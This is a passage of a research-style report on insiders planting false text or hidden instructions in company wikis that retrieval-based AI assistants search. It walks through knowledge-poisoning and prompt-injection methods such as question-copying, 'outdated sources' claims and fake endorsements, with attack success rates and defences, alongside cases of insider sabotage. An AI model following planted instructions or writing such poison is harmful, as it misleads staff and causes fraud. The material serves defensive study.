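# Insider-planted and contractor-planted backdoors in the internal knowledge that AI systems use

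## What planted knowledge is and how an AI assistant comes to use it

Organisations keep much of their working knowledge in wikis, shared drives, ticket archives, policy pages and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for operating a system). Employees used to search and read these themselves, but many now ask an AI assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches them and writes an answer with a large language model. Some assistants also act on what they retrieve, for instance by changing a record or sending a message. A *knowledge source* is any internal store of text that an AI system searches or loads, including agent memory, the notes that an AI system keeps from one task to the next.

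Most of the text in a knowledge source comes from *insiders*, who are employees or contractors with legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a 2012 definition from the US National Insider Threat Task Force that counts harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so insider risk includes carelessness. *Planted content* is narrower and covers only text that someone deliberately puts into a knowledge source to make an AI system give a wrong answer or take a harmful action later. An employee who misremembers a procedure and writes it down wrongly can cause the same wrong answer, and the page alone may not show whether the error was deliberate.

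A *leaver* is an employee or contractor whose work for the organisation is ending or has ended. An outsider who uses a hijacked insider account is a *compromised insider*, and gaining insider access can be easy. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examined a database that AI coding agents query to learn how a company's software fits together. In that paper, an insider is any authenticated user with write access. The agents' tools in the system studied shared one database session with no per-user permissions, so any authenticated tool session could write to the database. Programs on an employee's machine may also inherit access tokens stored there, which would give an intruder who runs code on that machine the employee's access without a password.

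### The supplier-payments page

Suppose a company's accounts team keeps a wiki page on paying suppliers. One rule on the page is that a clerk must phone a supplier, on a number already on file, before changing its bank details. The rule guards against a common fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier and writes to ask for future payments to go to a new account.

A contractor working on the finance system has permission to edit the page and adds an exception saying that certain changes need no call. The company never approved it. The contract ends in March, and the IT department closes the contractor's account the same day. In September a clerk receives a request to change a supplier's details and asks the assistant whether a call is necessary. The assistant answers that the case is exempt. The next payment goes to an account the contractor controls.

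The contractor needed only a single edit in plain English and did not break into any system. Sabotage by departing staff is much older than AI assistants, but it usually involved damaging a system or hiding code in one.

### From the page to the clerk's answer

Most such assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages fetched from a knowledge source when the question is asked. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a database of texts, a retriever that searches it, and the language model.

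Before anyone asks a question, indexing software cuts each document into passages, because a whole manual covers too many subjects to match one question well. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. At that setting, most sentences in a long file appear in two passages, and a short wiki page fits into one. The contractor's exception will therefore often be in the same passage as the genuine rule.

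An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The passages and their vectors together form the *index*, the searchable copy of the knowledge source. When the clerk types a question, the system converts that into a vector too, generally with the same embedding model, as Microsoft explains in its documentation for Azure AI Search. It then scores passages by how closely their direction matches the question's. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question vector **q** and the passage vector **p**:

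$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_j q_j p_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$$

In a made-up example where vectors have only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (4, −3) score 0. The arithmetic is the same for real vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of entries. OpenAI gives an example with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% although it shares no keyword with the question, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares several and scores 28%. The contractor therefore has to guess only the subject of the clerk's question, not its wording.

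The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, and OpenAI's returns at most ten by default. Microsoft notes that a vector query in Azure AI Search always returns *k* results if the index holds that many documents, even when some match poorly. If a page is the company's only text on a narrow subject, few other passages are therefore likely to outscore it when someone asks about that subject.

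Finally the application joins the retrieved passages, the clerk's question and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) into one text, the model's context, and the model writes its answer from that. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compress the whole process into one line:

$$a = G\big(q,\,R_k(q,K)\big)$$

Here *q* is the question, *K* the collection of passages, *R_k* the retriever, *G* the model and *a* the answer. The organisation's technical staff control *R_k* and *G*, but employees have write permission for *K* and routinely change it when they update a page or close a ticket. The contractor altered only *K* and did not need access to the model, because the system passes the text to the model whenever someone asks a question close enough to it.

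None of these steps tests whether a passage is true. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that a retriever returns whatever looks close to the question, correct or not. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) changed a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000 and measured a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the vectors of the old and new versions. A change of only $500 left a similarity of 0.9997. The scores are this high because many embedding models average over all the tokens in a passage, so altering a few tokens among hundreds barely moves the vector, however large the difference in dollars. Adding a sentence, like the contractor's exception, moves the vector further than changing a digit does, but the passage stays within the same subject, and the ranking depends only on that.

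Access controls do not close this gap, since they mostly govern who can read a file. Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on an organisation-wide index of text files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, and Microsoft states that users get results only from content they can already open. This protects confidential files, but it does not protect a clerk from planted information on the payments page, which the clerk is allowed to read. New files on shared sites are indexed daily and edits to indexed documents immediately, quite possibly before any colleague has looked at them.

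In *RAG security*, a practitioner's account, Schneider (2026) describes security teams that habitually screen what users type but let documents through because they are internal. That is one consultant's experience, but few defences in the research literature start with the stored knowledge either. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 works on the security of these systems. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 start by poisoning the stored knowledge before retrieval, while only four of the 56 mainly about defences start at that stage.

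### A false statement or an instruction

Planted content can carry either of two payloads. *ControlNET* (2025) similarly divides the poisoning of retrieval data into "knowledge poisoning" and "conversation hijacking".

The payload on the payments page is a false statement, which the model treats as evidence and repeats to the clerk as company policy. Saying that the model "believes" the statement is shorthand for this. Although the exception is phrased as a rule, it counts as a false statement because it addresses the company's clerks and misreports what the company requires of them. A clerk who read the page without any AI would be misled in the same way.

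An instruction payload is a command written for the model. On the same page, it might be a command to leave the telephone check out of every answer about bank details or, where the assistant can edit supplier records, to make the change itself. This is generally called *indirect prompt injection*, in which a model reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, trace the weakness to these systems' use of ordinary language for data, commands, policy and evidence alike. Developers can put markers around retrieved text and train models to treat it only as data, which helps but does not guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in that text.

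Slack's AI assistant had a flaw of this kind in August 2024. According to Schneider, someone with an account in a company's workspace could post instructions in a public channel. When the assistant later retrieved the message while answering a colleague, it could create a phishing link that leaked data from the colleague's conversation. Slack acknowledged and patched the flaw on the same day, and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

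*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of how the payloads differ in practice. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with an untrusted employee as the attacker. In the scenario, a saleswoman stores a fake report of falling sales next to her manager's genuine one. The attack failed when the fake report contained only false figures, because Copilot presented both reports with a link to each, and a director who saw the contradiction would have questioned the fake. The attack worked once the document also contained strings that steered Copilot, for instance to rely only on that document or to omit its source.

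False statements can do harm even without instructions. The fake sales report contradicted another document on the same point, but a false exception to a rule contradicts nothing, since the rule still stands for every other case and the company has no page stating that the exception does not exist. False statements are also harder to recognise than injected instructions. Zou and colleagues note that detectors of injected instructions have done well in earlier studies, but a sentence about payment policy contains no instruction to the model for them to find.

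### Why this is a backdoor, and how it differs from one in the model

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a backdoor in a language model as a special case of poisoning, in which the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Planted content fits this definition. From March to September the contractor's exception has no effect on the assistant, which answers questions about holidays and expenses as well as before. Then one condition is met, and the assistant produces the effect the contractor chose. The *trigger* is whatever makes dormant planted content take effect: a question, a phrase, a date, a particular user or an event.

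Some researchers use "backdoor" more strictly. Zhurekbay and colleagues distinguish "trigger-conditioned backdoors" from their own attack because those require the attacker to get chosen words into the user's question. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), by contrast, uses "trigger query" in its general definition of poisoning in these systems. The wider sense suits insiders better, because the clerk supplies the trigger simply by doing the job. In either sense the comparison is imperfect, because a backdoor is normally hidden, while anybody who opens the page can see the exception. It goes unnoticed only until someone who knows the real policy reads it.

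To put a backdoor in the model itself, an attacker has to corrupt the training data or tamper with the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Zou and colleagues observe that this is difficult when a company uses a model from a large developer, as most do. Such a backdoor is also a pattern spread through the weights, with no sentence that a reviewer could read. Planted content does not change the weights, so testing the model before deployment will not find the contractor's exception, and replacing the model with a newer one will not remove it.

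RoyChowdhury and colleagues consider attacks through documents easier to mount and harder to trace than poisoning during training. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second depends on whether the organisation logs which passages went into each answer. With such a log, an investigator can trace the clerk's bad advice to one sentence on one page, whereas a model's weights provide no comparable trail. Without one, the investigator would have to search a very large wiki for the source of the wrong answer.

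### What the insider can do, knows and loses

The insider in this threat model can create or edit text in at least one knowledge source, using permissions that came with the job, but cannot change the model, the retriever, the system prompt or the index settings. This insider is less powerful than the "insider or operator" in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's table of attackers, who has privileged access to logs, prompts and deployment settings. The contractor has roughly the same technical powers as an outsider who can get a document into the system, but the job also lets the contractor write where colleagues expect to find accurate information.

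Experiments often assume an attacker who knows very little. Zhurekbay and colleagues assume one who can plant only a single passage of at most 100 words and cannot read the other documents, query the assistant or learn which defences are active. They name insider contributions to company knowledge bases as one example of this situation. Zou and colleagues also assume an attacker who cannot see the stored texts or query the model, yet a few planted texts among millions were enough for the attack to work on most of their target questions.

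A real insider usually starts with more knowledge and access than the attacker in these experiments. The contractor can read the page before editing it, knows the vocabulary that clerks use, and may know which rules appear in only one place. If the contractor is allowed to use the assistant, they can ask it a test question after the edit to see whether its answer includes the exception. So the experiments probably understate how well an insider could fit a text to its target. They also rely on general-knowledge questions and large public collections, so how far their success rates apply to a company wiki is a matter of judgement.

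In March, the contractor cannot know how the clerk will phrase the question, which model the company will be running by September, or whether a colleague will have rewritten the page by then. After leaving, the contractor can no longer read the page, repair the exception if someone trims it, or check that it still works. An attacker using a compromised insider's account loses the same access when the organisation recovers the account, and will often have had less time to learn the organisation's procedures.

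Closing the contractor's account ended their permissions but left the page unchanged. The contractor remembers what the exception covers and, six months after losing all access, can still email the accounts team from outside, in a supplier's name, with new bank details that fall under it. That email prompts the clerk's question, so the contractor can choose the day the planted text takes effect.

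## What past sabotage by staff and contractors shows

Long before companies had AI assistants, some insiders planned sabotage that would take effect after they left. One method is the *logic bomb*, code planted in a computer system that runs when a chosen condition is met, such as a date, a log file reaching a certain size or a colleague logging in. Users notice nothing until then, and the insider may have been gone for months by the time the code runs. The contractor's exception on the payments page is also planted in advance and takes effect later, when the contractor may be gone.

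### Davis Lu's kill switch

Davis Lu joined a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, as a software developer in November 2007. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began to sabotage the company's systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's August 2025 press release *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, he had malicious code in place by 4 August 2019. Some of it crashed servers by repeatedly starting new threads (separate strands of work inside a program) without ending the old ones. Lu also deleted colleagues' profile files.

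Davis Lu added a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing an organisation's user accounts. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". The switch activated on 9 September 2019, when the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. It affected thousands of users around the world.

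The Ohio prosecutors' release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, says the company terminated Lu that day and disabled his credentials. But both releases give October 2019 as the end of his employment, which fits leave better than dismissal. Both also describe the disabling of his account as the condition he had set. These facts come from court documents and trial evidence. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, with restitution still to be decided. His employer lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

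Disabling Lu's account triggered the lockout, although security advice for departures usually starts with closing the person's accounts at once. Lu kept his access for five weeks after the code was in place, and disabling his account earlier in that period would only have caused the lockout sooner. To prevent it, somebody had to find the code before the account was disabled.

### The account that Opexus left open

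Closing accounts promptly would have made a great difference at Opexus, a Washington contractor that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. Opexus fired two employees, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting on 18 February 2025 after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of what allegedly followed. At about 4:50 p.m. the company cut off Sohaib's remote connection and disabled his Windows account. Five minutes later he tried to get in and failed, but Muneeb was still connected and told him so. At 4:56 Muneeb blocked other users from changing a government database and then deleted it. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs afterwards. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

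The courts have since settled much of this indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, records that Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On 7 May a jury found Sohaib guilty of conspiring to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and possessing guns as a convicted felon. The department's announcement of that verdict, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, draws on the trial evidence and repeats the figure of about 96 databases. But it spreads the deletions over several hours, while the indictment puts them within one, so the exact timings are best treated as allegations. The charges that Muneeb stole tax records and committed aggravated identity theft are also best treated as allegations, because neither is among the counts he admitted.

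The court had planned to sentence Sohaib on 9 September 2026. The case page, last updated in July, lists only a sentencing hearing on 16 December and does not show which brother it is for. No sentence for either appears to have been reported by early December.

Opexus told CyberScoop that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner" (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). It also admitted failings in the hiring. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation, among other crimes. Opexus ran background checks before hiring them in 2023 and 2024, but the checks went back only seven years, which was not far enough to include the pleas. It has since extended them to ten years.

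The deletions required a person with a working login to type commands. If Opexus had closed both accounts at 4:50, it would probably have prevented the deletions, unless Muneeb had another way in. But that would not have undone what the brothers did while still employed. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the firing, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint through a government portal that Opexus maintained, and gave it to Muneeb. The password was later used to open that person's email account.

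### How insiders got back in

Two prosecutions are too few to show what is typical. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 acts of sabotage committed between 1996 and 2002 at American organisations in critical infrastructure sectors, mostly information and telecommunications. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They read investigators' reports and court records, interviewed people involved, and traced each incident back from the first harm to when the insider had the idea.

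In 59% of the incidents the insider was a former employee or contractor. Only 43% of the insiders had authorised access when they attacked. Another 26% had left, but their employer had not disabled their access. The remaining 31% attacked even though their employer had disabled their access.

A third of the insiders attacked with someone else's username and password, and 20% used an unauthorised account that they had created themselves, often called a backdoor account. Several weeks after resigning from a company, one man changed its administrative passwords and deleted its entire billing system, using bogus accounts he had set up. Of the 26 cases with information on shared passwords, 65% involved an organisation that did not change them when an employee left. In the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage* (2005), Dawn Cappelli of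 CERT describes insiders who found the "one access control gap that was overlooked".

Backdoor accounts and planted content both remain after the insider's official account is closed, but backdoor accounts are easier to look for. An administrator can list every account and ask who owns each one, but can't tell from a list of wiki pages which sentence is false.

Most of the attacks came to light because something visibly went wrong. Keeney and colleagues report that people noticed an irregularity in the information or system in 63% of incidents and a system failure in 42%, with some overlap. In 71% of incidents, those who noticed included people outside the security staff, such as customers or supervisors. Investigators identified 75% of the insiders without any automated procedure, although system logs were part of the evidence in 70% of cases.

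### Code that outlasted its author

Sabotage through planted code was rarer. Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008), in *Spotlight On*, found programming techniques in only 15 of the more than 200 insider cases that CERT had collected, and logic bombs in six. Two of the 15 insiders worked as programmers, five were system administrators, and the others included two students and a salesman.

One programmer added two lines of code to his employer's main product, which handled communication between networks. He then left voluntarily. Five months later the code began to insert the letter "i" at random into the company's data stream, and customers' services suffered. He had submitted the change from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so the change history attributed it to his boss.

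An IT manager at a state agency disabled a single line of code that notified the security office whenever anyone used a certain function. This let him alter information unobserved, and his fraud went on for more than two years. The supplier-payments contractor does something similar with written text, because the false exception also switches off a check that everyone else assumes is still in use.

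Planted code can fail, too. A system administrator who feared being laid off wrote code to wipe critical data from more than 70 servers on his next birthday. He kept his job but left the code in place, and a programming error stopped it from running. He allegedly corrected the error, which he could do only because he was still employed, and reset the code for the following birthday. A few months before that date, a colleague investigating a system fault found the code and disabled it.

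Cappelli and colleagues think that in all fifteen cases, controls on changes to critical software might have revealed the tampering before it did harm. Some of the organisations logged such changes, but either their tools allowed a release without a second person's approval, or nobody checked the logs for unauthorised changes.

### Why the percentages are not rates

All these figures describe incidents that somebody discovered, attributed to a person and usually reported to the authorities. Keeney and colleagues found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and they warn that the cases may not represent others. They note that organisations may not report sabotage because the damage was too small to prosecute, the evidence was weak or they feared bad publicity. Ninety per cent of the insiders in the study faced criminal charges, a proportion unlikely to hold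 for workplace sabotage as a whole. Sabotage that looks like an honest mistake is probably the most under-represented kind, and it would include planted false statements.

The study also left out insiders who acted mainly for money, so it would have excluded the supplier-payments contractor. Revenge played a part in 84% of the incidents it included. The sample of 49 was small and not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points on the 43% with authorised access. CERT's 15 cases out of 200 are likewise a share of the cases in a database and can't be used to estimate how many employees plant code.

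The study shows that former staff have repeatedly got back in after their employers disabled their access. The incidents are more than twenty years old, and many organisations now manage accounts quite differently, so the study doesn't show how often this happens today.

### Stolen logins and false identities

The person using an account may not be its owner. An application developer in the 2005 study was laid off shortly before Christmas. Three weeks later he logged in remotely with a former colleague's username and password and defaced the company's web pages. An investigation failed to identify him, and a month and a half later he got in again and replaced 4,000 pricing records with false ones. He was by then a compromised insider. AI assistants now search business records of this kind, and one that answered customers from those records would have quoted the false prices.

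Workers hired under false identities are even harder to classify, because the employer creates their accounts and grants their permissions. Nisos (2026), a firm that investigates employment fraud, reported in May that a suspected North Korean IT worker had applied for a job there earlier in the year. It says that such workers pass interviews and then work remotely through "laptop farms", where local accomplices look after the equipment, and that some are among their employers' top performers. Nisos has a commercial interest in making the threat sound large, but it also cites Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which devotes a section to these workers and finds that they target technology companies most heavily.

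The application to Nisos was an attempt to gain entry, not an act of sabotage. A worker who is hired this way can often edit internal documents like any other contractor, and a good performance record gives colleagues little reason to doubt the worker's pages. If the employer later discovers the deception, it can list what the account changed, provided it kept the edit history. But it cannot rely on the named employee to explain those changes, because that person may never have worked there.

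### The missing AI case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a departed insider planting content for an organisation's AI system to use. In the Akhter case, the brothers used AI only for technical advice. The experiments on poisoned documents and the Slack flaw of 2024 show that planted text can influence an assistant, but they are not evidence that a departed insider has tried this.

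The lack of known cases may not be reassuring, because this kind of sabotage is hard to recognise. Lu's lockout affected thousands of people at once, so his employer could not have missed it. But if a clerk follows an AI assistant's bad advice about bank details and makes one wrong payment, the company may well put it down to ordinary supplier fraud. To recognise it as sabotage through an AI system, someone would have to find out that the clerk had asked the assistant, trace the answer to a particular page, and show that the page's author knew it was wrong. Many investigations would stop well before that. The lack of known cases could therefore mean that nobody has done this yet or that companies have not recognised it, so it can't be used to estimate how often leavers do it.

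### From code to documents

Of the lessons from logic bombs, the timing applies most directly to documents. The insider makes the change while still authorised, and the harm comes after the organisation has closed the account. Lu's case shows that an insider can also plan around the closure itself. The CERT cases show that the change can be tiny, and that the history may attribute it to an innocent colleague.

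Planted text is much less dependable than code. A correctly written logic bomb runs every time its condition holds, while a false sentence on a wiki works only if the assistant retrieves it and the model then relies on it. Lu's code checked whether his account was still enabled. Planted text could depend on the same check only if an AI system with access to the directory followed an instruction to perform it.

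But an insider needs far less technical skill and access to sabotage text than to sabotage software. In the 2005 study, 86% of the insiders held technical jobs, and 57% had received system administrator access when they were hired. The contractor on the payments page needed only permission to edit one page and a rough idea of what clerks ask. Many more employees meet that description, including people in finance, personnel and customer support whom no one would expect to be able to plant a logic bomb. Software teams also commonly require a second person to review a change before release, whereas on many wikis an edit goes live as soon as its author saves it.

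Intent is also harder to prove for a planted sentence than for planted code. Lu put his own initials in the name of his kill switch, and his search history showed that he had looked up how to hide processes and delete files quickly. There is no innocent explanation for code that locks out a whole company when one man's account closes. But a contractor who writes a wrong sentence about when to telephone a supplier can say that they misunderstood the rule or that a manager told them about the exception. The company could correct the page the same afternoon and never learn whether the error was deliberate.

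## How a planted document gets retrieved and believed

A planted passage can mislead an employee only if the retriever returns it for the employee's question and the model then follows it, even where other retrieved passages contradict it. Researchers have measured both steps since 2024.

### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues stated the attacker's problem formally in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker picks *M* target questions and a false answer for each, then writes a set of planted texts, Γ, that makes the system give as many of those false answers as possible. With *K* again standing for the collection of passages, *R_k* for the retriever and *G* for the model, the attacker tries to maximise

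$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\,G\big(q_i,\,R_k(q_i,K\cup\Gamma)\big)=a_i^{*}\,\big]$$

The term in square brackets counts as 1 when the system's answer to question *q_i* matches the attacker's answer *a_i\**, and as 0 otherwise. The whole expression is therefore the *attack success rate*, the share of target questions on which the attack works. From it Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a single planted passage *p*:

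$$p\in R_k(q,K\cup\{p\})\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(q,\{p\})=a^{*}$$

The retrieval condition, on the left, holds when *p* is among the *k* passages the retriever returns. Ties aside, that means fewer than *k* other passages score higher. The generation condition, on the right, holds when the model gives the false answer with *p* as its only context.

An attacker usually needs more than this generation condition, because on a company wiki the planted passage arrives together with others, some of them true. The model has to give the false answer in their presence too:

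$$G\big(q,\,R_k(q,K\cup\{p\})\big)=a^{*}$$

Whether it does depends partly on what else the company has written about the subject.

Each planted text in *PoisonedRAG* had two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to lead the model to the false answer. In the version of the attack that assumes no access to the retriever, the first part was a copy of the target question, because retrievers favor text that resembles the question. The second part was a passage of about 30 words that GPT-4 wrote to support the false answer.

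Zou and colleagues also tested each part alone on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. With only the copied question, the retriever returned the planted texts every time, but the model gave the false answer to just 3% of questions. With only the false claim, the retriever returned 48% of the planted texts, and the model gave the false answer to 69% of questions. With both parts, it gave the false answer to 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the false claim alone succeeded every time, so an attacker does not always need to copy the question.

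The main experiment used 100 target questions from each of three datasets, five planted texts per question, and a retriever that returned five passages. Each dataset's collection held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web documents. With GPT-4, the rates were 97%, 93% and 92%, respectively.

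Those numbers made the problem widely known, but they overstate what one planted page can do. Five planted texts can fill all five places, leaving the model with no true passage. When Zou and colleagues planted only one of the five texts, the success rate fell to between 44% and 54%, depending on the dataset. With three planted texts, it was between 78% and 84%.

### A ranking with one and three true documents

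Suppose the contractor puts the false exception on a new page, and the company, unlike the one in the earlier example, has a policy page stating that every change of bank details needs a call, without exception. The clerk asks the assistant whether a call is necessary, and the retriever returns the five highest-scoring passages. The scores here are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank with one true document | Rank with three true documents |
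|---|---|---|---|
| Payments policy (true) | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud guide (true) | 0.84 | absent | 2 |
| **Planted exception** | **0.83** | **2** | **3** |
| Training notes (true) | 0.79 | absent | 4 |
| Supplier registration form | 0.64 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff expenses | 0.57 | 4 | 6, not returned |
| Invoice disputes | 0.52 | 5 | 7, not returned |

With one true document, the planted page ranks second, and the model gets one passage on each side of the question. If the company also has a fraud guide and training notes that repeat the rule, the planted page drops to third but stays in the context, because the two extra documents displace only the pages on expenses and invoice disputes. To push the planted page out, the company would need five passages that score above 0.83. Adding true documents will therefore often fail to prevent retrieval, but here it gives the model three true passages instead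 of one to set against the planted page.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports an experiment on how much that ratio matters. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. They replaced the right answer with a wrong one in authentic documents, then mixed the altered documents with true ones. On average, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 32% of the time when there were as many false documents as true ones, and 9% of the time when there were three true documents for every false one.

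The researchers then added recent dates and invented endorsements from respected institutions to the false documents. The averages rose to 61% with equal numbers of true and false documents, and to 45% with three true documents for each false one. For GPT-4o, the three-to-one rate rose from 2.5% to 46%. Three true documents therefore protected well against a plain false one, but much less well against one that appeared official and up to date.

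The researchers chose questions that GPT-3.5 could already answer, so the models in that experiment could also use their own knowledge. No model has learned one company's private payment rules from public training data. A plain false page about those rules would probably succeed more than 9% of the time, although the experiment did not test this.

### Attacks that need one document

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, is meant to do with one document what *PoisonedRAG* did with five. A language model first lists the things the question mentions and how they relate. It then writes a passage that covers all of them and leads to the false answer, so the document resembles a complete answer, while each genuine document may hold only part of one. Finally, it adds the endorsement and the recent date. The document doesn't have to repeat the question word for word, yet the retriever returned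 it for 91% to 98% of questions.

The researchers tested six models on 100 questions from each of the three datasets that Zou and colleagues had used, retrieving five passages per question from the full collections. AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of MS-MARCO questions and 78% of Natural Questions. The *PoisonedRAG* method, limited to one document in the same test, averaged about 60%, 45% and 56% respectively.

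*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents another single-document attack. The planted document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and claims that several named authorities accept the new one. Across four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA questions and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO questions.

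These results are much less reliable than those for AuthChain. Lu and colleagues searched only small samples of each collection. For Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. This is very different from searching a wiki with one bad page among thousands. The results also vary considerably between runs. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the main experiment gave 88%, while a later comparison of retrievers gave 71% at what appear to be the same settings. That 17-point difference is larger than any improvement the paper reports over earlier attacks, which range from 0 to 11 points.

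In the *ToxicRAG* data on Natural Questions, the *PoisonedRAG* method put a planted document first for 90% of questions but succeeded on only 30% to 46%. The ToxicRAG method put one first for only 47% of questions, yet it succeeded far more often. The first-place counts are rough because they include documents planted for other questions, but they suggest that a planted passage needs only to be retrieved and to be more convincing than the other passages, even if it doesn't rank first.

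### Which designs resisted, and what that cost

Most of these experiments used the simplest kind of assistant, which searches once and answers. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared it with three other designs. All four used GPT-5-mini and the same 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, chosen so that a search of 2.7 million passages returned a correct passage among the first ten. Korn planted one document per question.

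In the *repeated search* design, the model decides what to search for, reads the results and can search again. In the *debate* design, a separate copy of the model reads each of the ten passages, the copies argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the final answer. In the *recursive* design, the model writes small programs to sort and compare all the passages (about 2,600) from every article that appears in the first search's results.

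Korn tried two kinds of planted text. The plain passage stated the false answer in an encyclopedia's style. The crafted passage began with the target question, then claimed that many sources were outdated and that the latest data supported the false answer. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which the planted passage reached the model.

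| Design | Correct without an attack | Success of plain false passage | Success of crafted passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92% | 49% | 82% | 6.4 seconds per answer (median) |
| Repeated search | 92% | 15% | 44% | 11 seconds |
| Debate | 57% | 45% | 46% | No definite answer to 41% of questions, even without an attack |
| Recursive | 92% | 16% | 24% | 79.5 seconds |

Repeated search seems to offer the best balance of protection and speed. It cut the success of a plain false passage by more than two thirds and added less than five seconds. The recursive design did best against the crafted passage, but it took twelve times as long as a single search. Korn could not tell whether it resisted because it compared passages more carefully or because one false passage among 2,600 has little influence. The results may understate how well the debate design works, since Korn's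 version answered far fewer questions correctly than its inventors had reported.

The crafted text succeeded more often than the plain one partly because the retriever returned it almost every time, while it returned the plain one for only about 62% of questions in the three designs that read ten passages at a time. But Korn attributes most of the difference to wording. In the single-search design, the crafted text's success rate was 50 percentage points higher across all questions. Retrieval accounted for 18 of those points, and the other 32 came from the text being more persuasive once the model had read it. In the repeated-search design, 63% of wrong answers repeated the attack's language about outdated sources or latest data.

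Company wikis routinely say that a new rule has replaced an old one, so a contractor could make that claim without colleagues finding it odd. The figures for the crafted passage may therefore be as relevant to an insider attack as those for the plain one.

Repeated search may also help less inside a company than it did in this experiment. Korn suggests that it works like a majority vote, because the model keeps looking and finds other sources that agree with each other. All 921 questions in the experiment had at least one correct passage to find. If the payments page is the only page on its subject, further searches will return the same page.

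*One Shot Dominance* tests two methods that change how the model uses retrieved passages. InstructRAG has the model write out which passages support an answer and why, while AstuteRAG has it compare the passages with what it remembers from training. With GPT-4o, they cut AuthChain's success rate from 81–88% to 23–40%. AstuteRAG's comparison would help little with the payments page, because the model remembers nothing about this company's rules.

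A more capable model is not a reliable remedy, although the choice of model does matter. Korn cites RAG Security Bench, a benchmark in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted poisoned texts markedly better than others. But Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, tested systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. After they added a few false links, the systems retrieved at least one of them for over 90% of the attacked questions. The models sometimes disregarded the false links, but those that were better at reasoning over such graphs were easier to mislead, presumably because they follow a chain of facts more faithfully even when it leads to a false conclusion.

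### What an insider adds

The attackers in these papers are outsiders who can add a document and know which question they want the system to answer wrongly. An insider may have four further advantages, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

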